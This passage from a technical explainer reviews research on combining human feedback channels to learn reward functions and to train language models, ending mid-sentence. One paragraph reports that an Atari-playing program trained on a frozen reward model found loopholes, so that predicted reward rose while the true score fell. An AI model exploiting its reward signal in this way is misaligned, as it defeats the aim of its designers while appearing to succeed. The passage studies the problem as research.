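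The biggest gains came in two games that the table leaves out, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The program made no progress in either with comparisons alone, but with demonstrations it averaged 3,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye. Both games give points rarely, so clips from early in training usually show no scoring, and the annotator has no basis for choosing between them. Shaikh and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their one-person email test, in which a model learned less from choices between drafts than from a few example emails.

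Comparisons also made up for weaknesses in the demonstrations. The combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and in Pong and Enduro it outplayed the demonstrator. In Private Eye, however, adding comparisons made the imitating program much worse unless the demonstrations were also used to generate comparisons.

Comparisons of the program's own play also helped catch its mistakes. When Ibarz and colleagues stopped updating the reward model and trained a new program on it, the new program found loopholes in three games, and its predicted reward kept rising while its true score fell. Fresh comparisons let the annotator mark down such behaviour as it appeared. Demonstrations are less suited to this, since an expert has no reason to demonstrate a loophole.

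The comparisons could not easily convey how much larger one reward was than another. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a reward of 10 against 11 produces the same answer as 10 against 100. This is the difficulty of telling A from B in the email example, and it arose here because the simulated annotator made no errors. Ibarz and colleagues give it as one reason for the low scores in Seaquest, where the program kept shooting enemies instead of bringing divers to the surface.

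### Asking about what the demonstrations left open

Ibarz and colleagues picked clips at random. A system that has seen demonstrations can do better by asking about whatever the demonstrations left uncertain. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes DemPref, a method for robots based on this idea.

DemPref describes each behaviour by a list of features, $\Phi$, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $\omega \cdot \Phi$. For emails, the features might be brevity and the absence of a greeting. Demonstrations $\xi_1, \xi_2, \ldots$ turn the system's initial beliefs about the weights into

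$$P(\omega \mid \xi_1, \xi_2, \ldots) \propto P(\omega)\,\exp\Big(\beta_D\,\omega \cdot \sum_i \Phi(\xi_i)\Big)$$

where $\beta_D$ is the rationality parameter for demonstrations. Weights that give the demonstrations a high reward become more probable. The formula omits the sum over everything else the person could have done, which saves a lot of computation but ignores her alternatives.

The system then looks for the comparison between two behaviours that should reveal most about the weights. Suppose the user has written a short email with no greeting, and the system thinks it equally likely that she cares only about length or only about greetings. Asking her to choose between a short email without a greeting and a long one with a greeting is useless, because both hypotheses predict the same answer. It is much better to ask her to choose between a short email with a greeting and a long one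 without, because the hypotheses predict different answers. If each hypothesis gives its predicted answer a probability of 88%, her choice provides about 0.47 bits of information on average, where one bit would be enough to identify the right hypothesis with certainty.

The person also has to be able to answer the question. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose owner might want it to merge at either 20 or 30 miles per hour. Asking her to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 would split the range in half, but she couldn't tell the two apart. DemPref avoids such questions by favouring pairs where each hypothesis about her preference predicts a confident answer and different hypotheses predict different answers. It stops asking when another answer is no longer expected to be worth the person's time.

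Bıyık and colleagues prove that a system gains the most information by collecting demonstrations before it asks questions. Demonstrations are equally informative whenever they arrive, but seeing them first lets the system choose better questions.

### One loss for every kind of feedback

DemPref needs someone to list the relevant features in advance. If the list omits greetings, no question can reveal that the user dislikes them. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) instead trains a neural network as the reward model and turns everything the person does into comparisons.

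A stated choice between two behaviours is already a comparison. For a demonstration, the system makes slightly distorted copies of the movement and treats the original as better than each copy. It compares a correction both with the stretch of movement that the person replaced and with distorted copies of the correction itself. The model then learns from all the pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, by minimising

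$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{demonstrations}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{corrections}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{choices}}$$

The number of copies affects how much each kind of feedback counts, and Mehta and Losey gave the three kinds equal importance.

The same could be done with emails by altering the one she wrote, but what the system learned would depend on the alterations. Copies with an extra paragraph would teach it that she likes brevity, while copies with scrambled grammar would teach it only that she likes grammatical sentences. She might also like a good paraphrase as much as her original, in which case it would be wrong to rank the original higher.

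Mehta and Losey tested the method with 15 simulated people, who taught a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee close to a table or around a laptop. Each version of the method received six inputs, so the versions that used more kinds of feedback didn't get more data. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two choices led to significantly lower regret than six inputs of any one or two kinds (p < 0.05).

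Timing may explain some of this. The demonstrations all arrived before the robot updated its reward model, whereas each correction responded to what the robot had just learned. Corrections alone gave lower regret than demonstrations and choices together, so the choice of channels and the timing of updates also matter. The full mixture performed about as well as a version of reward-rational choice that was given all the relevant features in advance.

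### When another channel makes things worse

The widest comparison of feedback types is by Metz and colleagues, whose 2025 experiments covered six types in ten simulated environments. Six were walking, running or swimming tasks, three were driving tasks, and one required a robot arm to push an object into place. The researchers used programs already trained on the true reward function to simulate the feedback, up to 10,000 items of each type for each dataset:

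- **Ratings** scored a segment of behaviour, up to 50 steps long, from 1 to 10 according to its true reward.
- **Comparisons** picked the segment with the higher reward, leaving out pairs that were nearly equal.
- **Corrections** paired a segment with an expert program's attempt from the same starting point, if the expert did better.
- **Demonstrations** used the same expert attempts without the original segments.
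- **Descriptions** grouped similar situations and actions into 10,000 clusters and gave the average true reward of each.
- **Descriptive comparisons** said which of two clusters had the higher average reward.

Reward models for ratings and descriptions learned to predict the numbers. The other four learned through the Bradley–Terry model.

Programs trained on a single type of feedback often did well, and comparisons had no general advantage over the other types. Descriptions and descriptive comparisons usually gave the best results, though demonstrations worked best in the swimming task. Descriptions were also the most robust when Metz and colleagues added errors to the feedback. When they reduced the amount of feedback, comparisons still did relatively well. But the results for descriptions are little help in choosing which type to use with people, because a description here is an accurate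 average reward for a cluster of situations, and nobody could supply 10,000 of those. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback would be difficult to collect in practice.

A reward model that closely matched the true rewards didn't always produce good behaviour. In the Ant walking task, the reward models' scores correlated strongly with the true rewards, but the trained programs performed poorly. In Humanoid, another walking task, programs came close to expert performance despite a much weaker correlation, particularly with demonstrations. So the accuracy of the reward model's scores isn't enough to judge a combination of channels.

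To combine the types, Metz and colleagues put the outputs of the six reward models on a common scale and averaged them. In a second version, models that were more certain counted for more:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\sum_i r_i/\sigma_i}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score from the model for feedback type $i$, and $\sigma_i$ measures how much that model's sub-models disagree. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the combination matched the best single feedback type and clearly beat the average one. In Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than the average single type and sometimes did worse.

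Earlier trials in HalfCheetah suggest one reason: a weak type of feedback may make a combination worse. Every pair of types that left out corrections, the weakest type there, did better than either type alone, and groups of three also did much better without corrections. Each result comes from only four training runs, but a plain average does give a misleading model the same weight as a good one. Weighting by certainty may not solve this, because sub-models trained on the same misleading data may agree with each other.

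### Tests with people

In each of these simulations, a single reward function generated every kind of feedback. People might not be so consistent, and far fewer results come from human feedback.

Ibarz and colleagues repeated some of their runs with human contractors labelling the pairs. The program did better with them in Beamrider and about equally well in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs, which did little harm except in Montezuma's Revenge. They also seem to have had goals other than a high score. In Pong and Breakout they favoured clips where the program hit the ball over clips where it scored. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which don't lower the score, so the program became passive. All these runs included demonstrations, so we can't tell from them how much demonstrations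 add when people make the comparisons.

Bıyık and colleagues ran two user studies with a robot arm. They report that DemPref learned reward functions more efficiently than the alternatives, including methods limited to one source, and that people preferred using it. They also mention an earlier finding that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. A car that learned only from demonstrations would drive like its owner, but a few well-chosen questions could correct that.

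Mehta and Losey recruited 15 people from their university and assigned five to each of three tasks, one of which was scooping with a cup and then pouring. Each participant taught the robot with four methods, giving six inputs for each. For the new method, they gave two demonstrations, two corrections and two choices. For the Atari method, they gave two demonstrations and four choices. The other two methods could learn from both demonstrations and corrections, but participants gave only demonstrations.

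The new method had lower regret than all three other methods in the task of keeping away from the user. In the other two tasks it beat two of them, including the Atari method (p < 0.05). Participants also rated it the best learner. The choice of algorithm accounted for about 46% of the variation in those ratings, after adjusting for some people giving higher ratings in general. However, the four algorithms differed in much more than the kinds of feedback they used. The Atari method, for instance, learned by trial and error, which is hard to do with so little data. Participants were no more keen to give several kinds of feedback after using the new method than after using the others, so the study gives little reason to think people value variety for its own sake.

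### Training language models on both

None of these experiments used LLMs, which Metz and colleagues name as an important next test. Developers already combine demonstrations and comparisons by training an LLM on demonstrations first. This step, SFT, makes good outputs likely enough to appear among the model's drafts. People then choose between drafts, and RLHF or DPO trains the model on their choices. As in the Atari games, this order makes sense because a model learns little from choices between bad drafts.

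The second stage uses the model that SFT produced but not the demonstrations themselves, and it can undo some of what the first stage taught. DPO rewards a wider gap between the preferred and the rejected output, even if both become less likely. Suppose two short replies each start with a probability of 0.01, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.008 and the rejected one to 0.001. With the penalty strength α set to 1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.12, even though the model has become less likely to write the reply that the user preferred.

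Joint training guards against this by adding the SFT loss to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The SFT part can use separate demonstrations or the preferred output from each pair. In the example, it uses the preferred reply and rises from 4.61 to 4.83 as that reply becomes less likely. If λ is above about 2.6, this change raises the total loss, so training would not favour it.

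Odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines the two parts differently. It needs neither a separate SFT stage nor the starting model as a reference. It adds to the SFT loss a term that compares the odds of the two outputs, $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is an output's probability averaged over its length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p_w/(1-p_w)}{p_l/(1-p_l)}\right)$$

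As before, $w$ marks the preferred output and $l$ the rejected one.

Whether to keep training on demonstrations probably depends on how good they are. Ibarz and colleagues normally kept an imitation term throughout training, but they also tried gradually removing it. Scores improved in Enduro, where the demonstrator was poor, and fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the program depended on the demonstrations. Similarly, a large λ suits a user whose own emails are just what she wants, but it would keep the assistant's drafts shorter than the slow typist would like.

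## What goes wrong when a system misjudges how reliable each kind of feedback is?

If a system overestimates how reliable one kind of feedback is, that feedback can outweigh better evidence from another. Suppose the user from the worked example, who either wants short emails or doesn't care about length, picks the short draft from ten pairs in a row. If the system assumes β is 2, it treats each pick as 1.76 times as likely if she wants short emails as if she doesn't care, so ten picks give odds of about 288 to 1 that she wants them. If she picks carelessly and β is really 0.5, the ratio for each pick is only 1.24, and the odds should be about 9 to 1.

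Now suppose she also writes three emails herself, with more care (β = 2), and all three are long. If we ignore the effort of typing, each long email is 3.7 times as likely to come from someone who doesn't care about length, so together they give odds of about 51 to 1 against her wanting short emails. When the system combines these emails with her picks, using the correct β for the picks gives odds of 5.7 to 1 that she doesn't care about length, while using β = 2 for the picks as well gives the same odds that she wants short emails.

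Ten identical picks don't prove that she is reliable, even though someone who wants short emails and has a β of 0.5 would produce that run less than 1% of the time. Someone who always clicks on whichever draft is quicker to read would produce it every time.

### Estimating β for each kind of feedback

Researchers often set β to 1, or another fixed number, for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested how much this harms learning. Their simulated people moved around a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, and the system had to learn the reward for each of the four colours. It could learn from demonstrations, from comparisons between two routes, or from the point at which the person stopped a robot along its route.

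To estimate β, the researchers first gave the person a reward function that the system also knew. That left β as the only unknown in the formula, so the system could choose the value that made the person's acts most probable. The researchers calibrated β on four known reward functions, with five pieces of feedback on each. The system then had five more pieces of feedback to learn an unknown reward function.

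When the simulated people made many errors, a system that assumed β was 1 did much worse than one that estimated β. The estimates were accurate enough that the second system did about as well as one that knew the true β.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the user wants short emails but picks a long draft by mistake. If the system assumes a β of 0.5, the probability of that pick under her true reward function is 0.38. At 2 it is 0.12, and at 5 it is 0.007, so at 5 a single mistake almost rules out her true reward function. If she never makes mistakes, her true reward function remains one of the best explanations of her behaviour whatever β the system assumes, and a low value only makes the system less confident. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring on the low side when a good estimate isn't available.

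This advice is less safe when a system combines several channels, because underestimating the reliability of one gives the others too much influence. In the email example, suppose the system correctly uses a β of 0.5 for the picks but also uses 0.5 for the emails she wrote with care. The evidence from those emails shrinks from 51:1 to about 2:1, and the system makes the same mistake as before, concluding at 4:1 that she wants short emails, even though it hasn't overestimated the reliability of any channel.

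Ghosal and colleagues found that underestimating reliability also causes problems when the system can choose what to ask for. In one simulation, β was 10 for comparisons, 1 for stopping the robot and 0.1 for demonstrations. A system that assumed 1 for all three underrated the comparisons, and using the correct values to choose its questions helped a lot. In another simulation, the default was too high for every kind of feedback, and the correct values helped mostly with interpreting the answers.

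The best question to ask also depends on β, even when the person is equally reliable in every channel. Demonstrations were the most informative feedback when people were reliable, but comparisons were more informative when they weren't. A careless demonstrator chooses among many options, most of which reveal little about what she wants, whereas a comparison limits her to two that the system selected because they differ in a useful way. So it isn't always best to follow the usual practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons, as Ibarz and colleagues and Bıyık and colleagues did.

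A system should presumably also consider how much effort each kind of feedback takes, which Ghosal and colleagues left out. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) have a robot weigh the expected information from each format, the effort it takes and the chance that the person will respond, but they assume that any feedback the robot receives is accurate. An email assistant would need to consider both effort and reliability, since tapping one of two drafts takes little effort partly because people do it without much thought.

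Ghosal and colleagues also tested their method on seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. They deliberately made the demonstrations hard by using slippery controls. Estimating β improved what the system learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the system chose which of the two to ask for. With so few people and such awkward controls, the study can't show how much β varies between kinds of feedback in ordinary use.

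Calibration is also difficult outside a laboratory. An email assistant might ask the user to pretend she likes formal emails and then check how consistently she picks them, but she might concentrate harder on the test than on her own email. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is artificial and suggest that a system could instead estimate β while the reward function is still unknown.

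People's errors aren't purely random either. In further simulations, estimating β helped when people were short-sighted or focused too much on extreme moments. For people with both biases, estimating β reduced regret from 0.37 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is no better than random. A system that knew the exact biases reached 0.05. But estimating β didn't help when people were too optimistic about outcomes, and regret grew as that bias became stronger.

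### How economists put two kinds of choice on one scale

Economists who study travel and shopping faced this problem decades earlier. They had *stated-preference* data, such as survey answers about which train people would take at a given price, and *revealed-preference* data about the trips people had made. A survey can ask about trains that don't exist yet, but people may answer it less carefully than they make real purchases. In 1990 Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa developed a way to estimate one model from both. It assumes that both kinds of data reflect the same tastes but that one kind may be noisier.

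Let $x_j$ list the features of option $j$, and let $w$ be the weights that a person gives to those features. The model is the same Boltzmann formula, with $w \cdot x_j$ as the reward of option $j$. In place of a single β, each source of data has its own *scale parameter*. As with β and the reward function, one source can reveal only the product of the scale and the weights. With two sources, researchers can set the scale of the revealed choices to 1 and estimate the scale of the stated choices relative to it, which we can call $\theta$. They look for the $w$ and $\theta$ that maximise the joint log-likelihood:

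$$L(w, \theta) = \sum_{n \,\in\, \text{revealed}} \log P(c_n \mid w, 1) \;+\; \sum_{m \,\in\, \text{stated}} \log P(c_m \mid w, \theta)$$

Here $c_n$ and $c_m$ are the options that people chose, and the last entry in each bracket is the scale. A $\theta$ of 0.5 means that the noise in the stated choices has four times the variance of the noise in the revealed ones. Unlike the calibration of Ghosal and colleagues, this method doesn't require anyone to act on a made-up preference, because the shared weights make the two scales comparable. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada used it in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data* to predict how changes in service would affect travellers' choices between rail and other transport, and report that their model accurately reproduced the observed totals.

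The method depends on the weights really being the same. Suppose an assistant estimates two weights separately from each of three channels, and gets these invented results:

| Feature | Picks | Edits | Emails she writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| No greeting | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

Both weights from the edits are three times those from the picks, so one set of weights fits both channels if the edits have three times the scale of the picks. Changing the scale can't reconcile either channel with the emails she writes, where she seems to like greetings.

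Real estimates contain sampling error, so the ratios would never match exactly. Swait and Louviere (1993) devised a test for whether the mismatch is larger than chance would produce. Researchers first fit each source separately, which gives log-likelihoods $L_1$ and $L_2$. They then fit both together, with one set of weights and a free relative scale, which gives $L_J$. The test statistic is

$$\Lambda = -2\,\big[L_J - (L_1 + L_2)\big]$$

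With $K$ weights, the separate fits have $2K$ free parameters and the joint fit has $K + 1$. If the true weights agree, $\Lambda$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $K - 1$ degrees of freedom, the difference between the two counts. For example, with five weights, separate log-likelihoods of −410 and −265, and a joint log-likelihood of −678, $\Lambda$ is 6. This is below the 5% threshold of 9.49 for four degrees of freedom, so the researchers wouldn't reject equal weights. They could then fix $\theta$ at 1, refit the joint model and use the drop in log-likelihood, with one degree of freedom, to test whether the two sources are equally noisy.

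If length is the only feature, $K - 1$ is zero, so there is nothing to test. An assistant that tracks only length can explain any difference in the size of the weight on length between edits and picks as a difference in noise. It needs at least one more feature to find out whether the user cares relatively more about length when she edits than when she picks.

Passing the test doesn't prove the weights are equal, since a small sample might not reveal a difference. The usual scale correction also assumes that all observations are independent. *Combining RP and SP data* points out that this isn't strictly true when the same person answers a series of survey questions. The same problem applies when a user makes all her picks and edits in one hurried afternoon.

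### Assuming options the person didn't have

A system can also be wrong about what the person was choosing from, and a better estimate of β won't correct that. Suppose the user's phone shows her two suggested replies, one of 200 words and one of 250. She wants short emails, so she picks the 200-word reply. The system wrongly models her options as replies of 50, 100 and 200 words, so it treats her choice as the longest.

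If reward rises or falls by 1 for every 100 words and β is 2, the pick is 2.7-to-1 evidence that she wants short emails rather than long ones. The system treats it as 24-to-1 evidence that she wants long ones. A lower β would make the system less confident, but it would still favour the wrong answer.

Freedman and colleagues studied errors of this kind in four simulated 20-by-20 grids containing lava. A simulated person gave the best demonstration available to her, and the system interpreted it using a different choice set from hers. They compared the resulting behaviour with what the system would have done if it had known her actual choice set. They tested 24 pairs of choice sets for each type of error.

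At least half the time, the error caused no loss, because the system learned something slightly different but still chose an equally good route. The average loss was also close to zero whenever both sets included the best demonstration. The worst results came when the system's set included a best option that the person didn't have and also left out some options that she did have. The average loss was then 2.06, and the largest was 24.7, in a task where reaching the goal was worth 2. When the system's set included the better option she lacked but left out none of hers, the average loss was only 0.23.

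The phone example shows why. When the system's set leaves out the 250-word reply, the user's pick looks like the worst choice for someone who wants short emails. Adding that reply to the set cuts the evidence for long emails from 24 to 1 to about 7 to 1, because someone who wanted long emails would probably have picked 250 words. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set for this reason. That reduces the harm here, but the system still reaches the wrong conclusion. It would do better to record which replies the phone displayed.

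Edits are harder, because the user isn't shown the alternatives. For corrections, Metz and colleagues define the choice set as every change that would turn the original behaviour into some other possible behaviour. For an email, that would include rewriting the whole draft. But a user with one hand free who can only delete a line is choosing from a much smaller set, so she may leave faults in the draft that she doesn't accept.

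### People who are trying to teach

People who know the system is learning from them may act to make their preference clear instead of doing what they like best. A user who wants her assistant to write less might demonstrate with a five-word email, shorter than anything she would normally send. A system that assumes this is the length she prefers may write drafts that are too short.

The opposite mistake is to treat a user's ordinary work as a deliberate lesson. If she writes a routine 80-word email, the system may infer that she doesn't want brevity, because someone teaching that preference would have shown it more clearly.

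Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call people *literal* if they simply pursue what they want and *pedagogic* if they act to teach. They asked whether it is worse to mistake a literal person for a pedagogic one or the reverse. In one of their examples, a robot watches someone walk along a pavement and must work out whether walking on the grass is also allowed. If it is, a literal person uses either route equally often, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Starting from even odds, a robot that assumes the person is literal gives a probability of 2/3 that the grass is forbidden. A robot that assumes the person is teaching becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, and may well be wrong if the person was only walking home.

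Milli and Dragan prove that a system that mistakes a literal person for a teacher never does better than one that mistakes a teacher for a literal person. When the person is literal, a system that expects literal behaviour does at least as well as one that expects teaching. If the person then starts to teach, the system that expects literal behaviour does no worse than before, because Milli and Dragan define teaching as behaviour that helps such a system at least as much as literal behaviour does. The proof covers any task in which the person and the system share the same goal, but it assumes that people's attempts to teach don't backfire, which might not hold for the user with the five-word email.

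Milli and Dragan checked this result against human behaviour using an earlier experiment with 60 online participants. Each participant moved across a grid with tiles of three colours, and each colour could be safe or cost points. Some participants, the literal ones, were paid only for their own route. The others, the teachers, knew that another person would learn from their route and were also paid for that person's points. As the theory predicts, expecting teaching from literal participants gave less accurate inferences than reading teachers literally. More surprisingly, reading the teachers literally was also slightly more accurate than expecting them to teach, although that difference wasn't significant.

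One reason may be that people teach inconsistently. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the participants who had been asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the accuracy of the system that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the literal system's accuracy hardly changed. Inconsistency explains only part of the gap, because 90% would still have beaten the literal system.

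A model that predicted people's routes better didn't help either. Milli and Dragan show that a model can be better at predicting what people do but worse at inferring what they want. So if β is estimated from a user's behaviour, the value that best predicts her picks may not be the one that best recovers her preference.

People may often be trying to teach the system when they make the comparisons used to train language models. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, describe earlier findings that people often change their answers when they believe a system will learn from them, and sometimes override their own judgement to teach it a norm they think it should follow.

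### Comparisons that judge decisions instead of results

When people compare two stretches of behaviour, systems usually assume that people prefer the one with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where each stretch leads. In one of their examples, one car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another scrapes along a wall as it escapes a crash. The first car has the higher total so far because it hasn't lost anything, but most people would probably prefer the second.

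Knox and colleagues propose that people compare stretches by their *regret*. Here the word means how far a stretch of behaviour falls short of the best decisions available, and not, as before, the loss from acting on a wrong estimate. If each action has a predictable result, the regret of a stretch $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

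where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward that anyone could still collect from situation $s$. The first car has a high regret because its prospects have collapsed.

The distinction makes no difference when a user compares two finished emails, because nothing follows them, but it could matter when she compares two half-finished conversations with an assistant. Suppose the assistant asks who the email is for in one conversation and immediately produces a mediocre draft in the other, and she prefers the first. A system that only adds up rewards might infer that she enjoys answering questions. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes the general form of this error, in which the system learns how good each action is compared with the best alternative and then treats that as the reward.

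Knox and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which a van makes deliveries on a 10-by-10 grid. They taught online workers the rewards, in dollars, then asked each to compare 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Because they had set the rewards themselves, they could check which account predicted the choices better.

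The prediction error, measured by the same kind of loss that trains a reward model, was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for total reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The researchers fitted β separately for each account, so a poor choice of β doesn't explain the difference. When the difference in total reward was held constant, people's choices still depended on how a route changed the van's prospects. With few preferences to learn from, reward functions learned from regret led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from total reward, but both accounts did well with enough data. These results come from one game, and a loss of 0.57 is still far from perfect.

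Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit the model instead of changing the model to fit people. They trained participants to judge routes by total reward or by regret, and the participants' choices came to follow whichever rule they had learned. In a follow-up, however, participants who had to apply their training to a new task didn't follow one of the rules at all, possibly because they were tired. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, which were significant for some rules and settings but not for others. Rewording may still be worth trying because it takes much less effort than training. To learn what its user would send, an email assistant could ask "Which of these would you send?" instead of "Which is better?"

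### When the weights themselves differ

Correcting the scale can't help if the weights differ between channels. In the table of invented weights, the user's edits suggest that she dislikes greetings, but the emails she writes suggest that she likes them. If the two channels have equal scales and similar amounts of data, a joint model puts the weight on greetings near zero, so the assistant treats her as indifferent to them, which neither channel supports. Increasing one channel's scale only pulls the compromise towards that channel.

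Researchers can instead let the weight on greetings differ between the channels while keeping a common weight for brevity. This model can predict both her edits and her own emails, but it doesn't determine which greeting weight the assistant should use for the next draft.

Unequal weights don't prove that she has two preferences, either. She might remove greetings from drafts because the assistant's are too gushing, and write plain ones herself. She then has one preference, for plain greetings, and the system's features are too crude to describe it. A wrong choice set, an attempt to teach or a judgement based on regret can also produce unequal weights from a single preference. Before concluding that she wants different things in different channels, a developer should check which drafts she saw, whether she knew the assistant was learning from her, and what it had asked her to compare.

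## What should a system learn from an edit?

Suppose the assistant drafts a 200-word email and the user deletes a 60-word paragraph before sending it. The remaining 140 words may be just what she wanted, in which case the assistant could learn to write emails like the edited one. But she may have wanted an even shorter email and stopped editing because this one was good enough to send. In that case the assistant should conclude only that she preferred 140 words to 200.

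### Learning from small improvements

A system can learn from edits even if none of them produces the ideal text. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) proved this for a setting they call coactive learning. In each round $t$, the system receives a request $x_t$ and offers an output $y_t$, and the user returns a somewhat better one, $\bar{y}_t$. The system never observes rewards, only which of the two outputs the user preferred.

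As in DemPref, the reward is a weighted sum of features, $w^* \cdot \phi(x, y)$. The system keeps its own weights $w_t$, which start at zero, and always offers the output that they score highest. After each correction it updates them:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(x_t, \bar{y}_t) - \phi(x_t, y_t)$$

The system adds the features of the user's version to its weights and subtracts the features of its own version. If the features are the number of paragraphs and the presence of a greeting, cutting one paragraph lowers the weight on paragraphs by 1. The weight on greetings stays the same because both versions have a greeting. If the user changes nothing, all the weights stay the same.

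How fast the system learns depends on how much of the available improvement the user makes. Shivaswamy and Joachims call this fraction α, but we write $\kappa$ because α already stands for the penalty in DPO:

$$r(x_t, \bar{y}_t) - r(x_t, y_t) \;\ge\; \kappa\,\big[r(x_t, y_t^*) - r(x_t, y_t)\big] - \xi_t$$

Here $y_t^*$ is the best possible output, and $\xi_t$ is slack for rounds in which she improves the draft by less than that fraction. If the draft is worth 2 to her, her edited version 4 and the best email 10, she has closed a quarter of the gap, so $\kappa = 0.25$ fits without slack.

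Averaged over $T$ rounds, the regret (the reward lost by not offering the best output) satisfies

$$\text{average regret} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\kappa T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t + \frac{2R\,\lVert w^* \rVert}{\kappa\sqrt{T}}$$

where $R$ limits the length of the feature vectors. The second term shrinks as the rounds accumulate. A user who closes a quarter of the gap each time makes it four times as large as one who closes all of it, so the system needs 16 times as many rounds for the same guarantee. Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that no algorithm can beat the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate in general.

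The proof limits how long the weight vector can grow. The system always offers the option its current weights score highest, so a correction never has a positive dot product with those weights. This keeps the length of $w$ at or below $2R\sqrt{T}$. But each correction also raises $w \cdot w^*$ by the reward the user gained from it. If she kept making large improvements, $w \cdot w^*$ would soon exceed what the length of $w$ allows. Her improvements must therefore shrink on average, and since each one closes a fixed fraction of the gap, the average gap must shrink too.

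The first term matters when a user stops editing once a draft is good enough. Suppose she never edits a draft that is within one unit of her ideal. Each round with such a draft can need slack of up to $\kappa$, so the first term can stay as high as 1 however long the system runs.

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested the basic assumption on data from 16 undergraduates who had answered ten questions using Google. They treated clicks as corrections, moving the clicked results to the top of the ranking. According to five assessors' relevance judgements, the new ranking was better for about 60% of the queries and worse for about 10%. Clicks remained informative when the researchers had secretly reversed the order of the results. The students were looking for answers and never rearranged anything, so the study provides little evidence about how people edit text.

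*Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) extended the theory to experts who can make only small, local improvements. It also changed the goal from maximising the reward of the outputs to minimising the effort experts spend on corrections. For a writing assistant, that effort is roughly how much the user edits its drafts.

### Three ways to train on one edit

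Misra and colleagues point out that an edited draft gives an LLM three kinds of training signal. Below, $x$ is the request, $y$ the draft and $y'$ the user's version.

The system can treat $y'$ as an example to copy. This is SFT, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y'_i \mid x_i)$$

It can also treat $y'$ as preferred to $y$ and average the usual DPO loss over the log. That loss is $-\log \sigma\big(s(y') - s(y)\big)$, with $s(y) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ as before.

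Or it can treat the edit cost $c_i$ as a penalty on the draft. It first trains a cost model $f$ to predict how much the user will change a draft, and then trains the LLM to write drafts with a low predicted cost:

$$\mathcal{L}_{f} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i, y_i) - c_i\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cost}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[f(x, y) + \alpha \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

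For the deleted paragraph, the cost method records that she deleted 60 of the draft's 200 words, a cost of 0.3, but not which words.

The three methods differ in what they learn from a draft the user doesn't edit. SFT treats it as another good example, and the cost method gives it a cost of zero. DPO learns nothing from it, because $y$ and $y'$ are the same text and their difference is always zero. If the user rarely edits, DPO ignores most of the log. That may be sensible if she sends drafts without reading them, but it discards useful evidence if she reads them and likes them.

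The cost method has its own weakness, because the cost model is trained only on drafts by the original LLM. It may wrongly predict a low cost for a kind of draft missing from its training data, and the LLM will then learn to write that kind. Misra and colleagues' version guards against this by using the highest cost predicted by any model that fits the log. They analysed it mathematically but did not run it, because it was too difficult to implement.

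Other systems infer a written preference from edits, or reward code that users leave in place.

### When a comparison is better than an example

To compare the methods, Misra and colleagues use the assumption from the first section, that a user's edits favour one text over another in the same ratio as her ideal LLM does. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that the user turns draft $y$ into $y'$, and let $c(x, y)$ be the average edit cost of $y$. The ideal LLM for her is $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{-c(x,y)/\alpha}$, which favours drafts that she would edit little. The assumption, which they call the *balance equation*, is then

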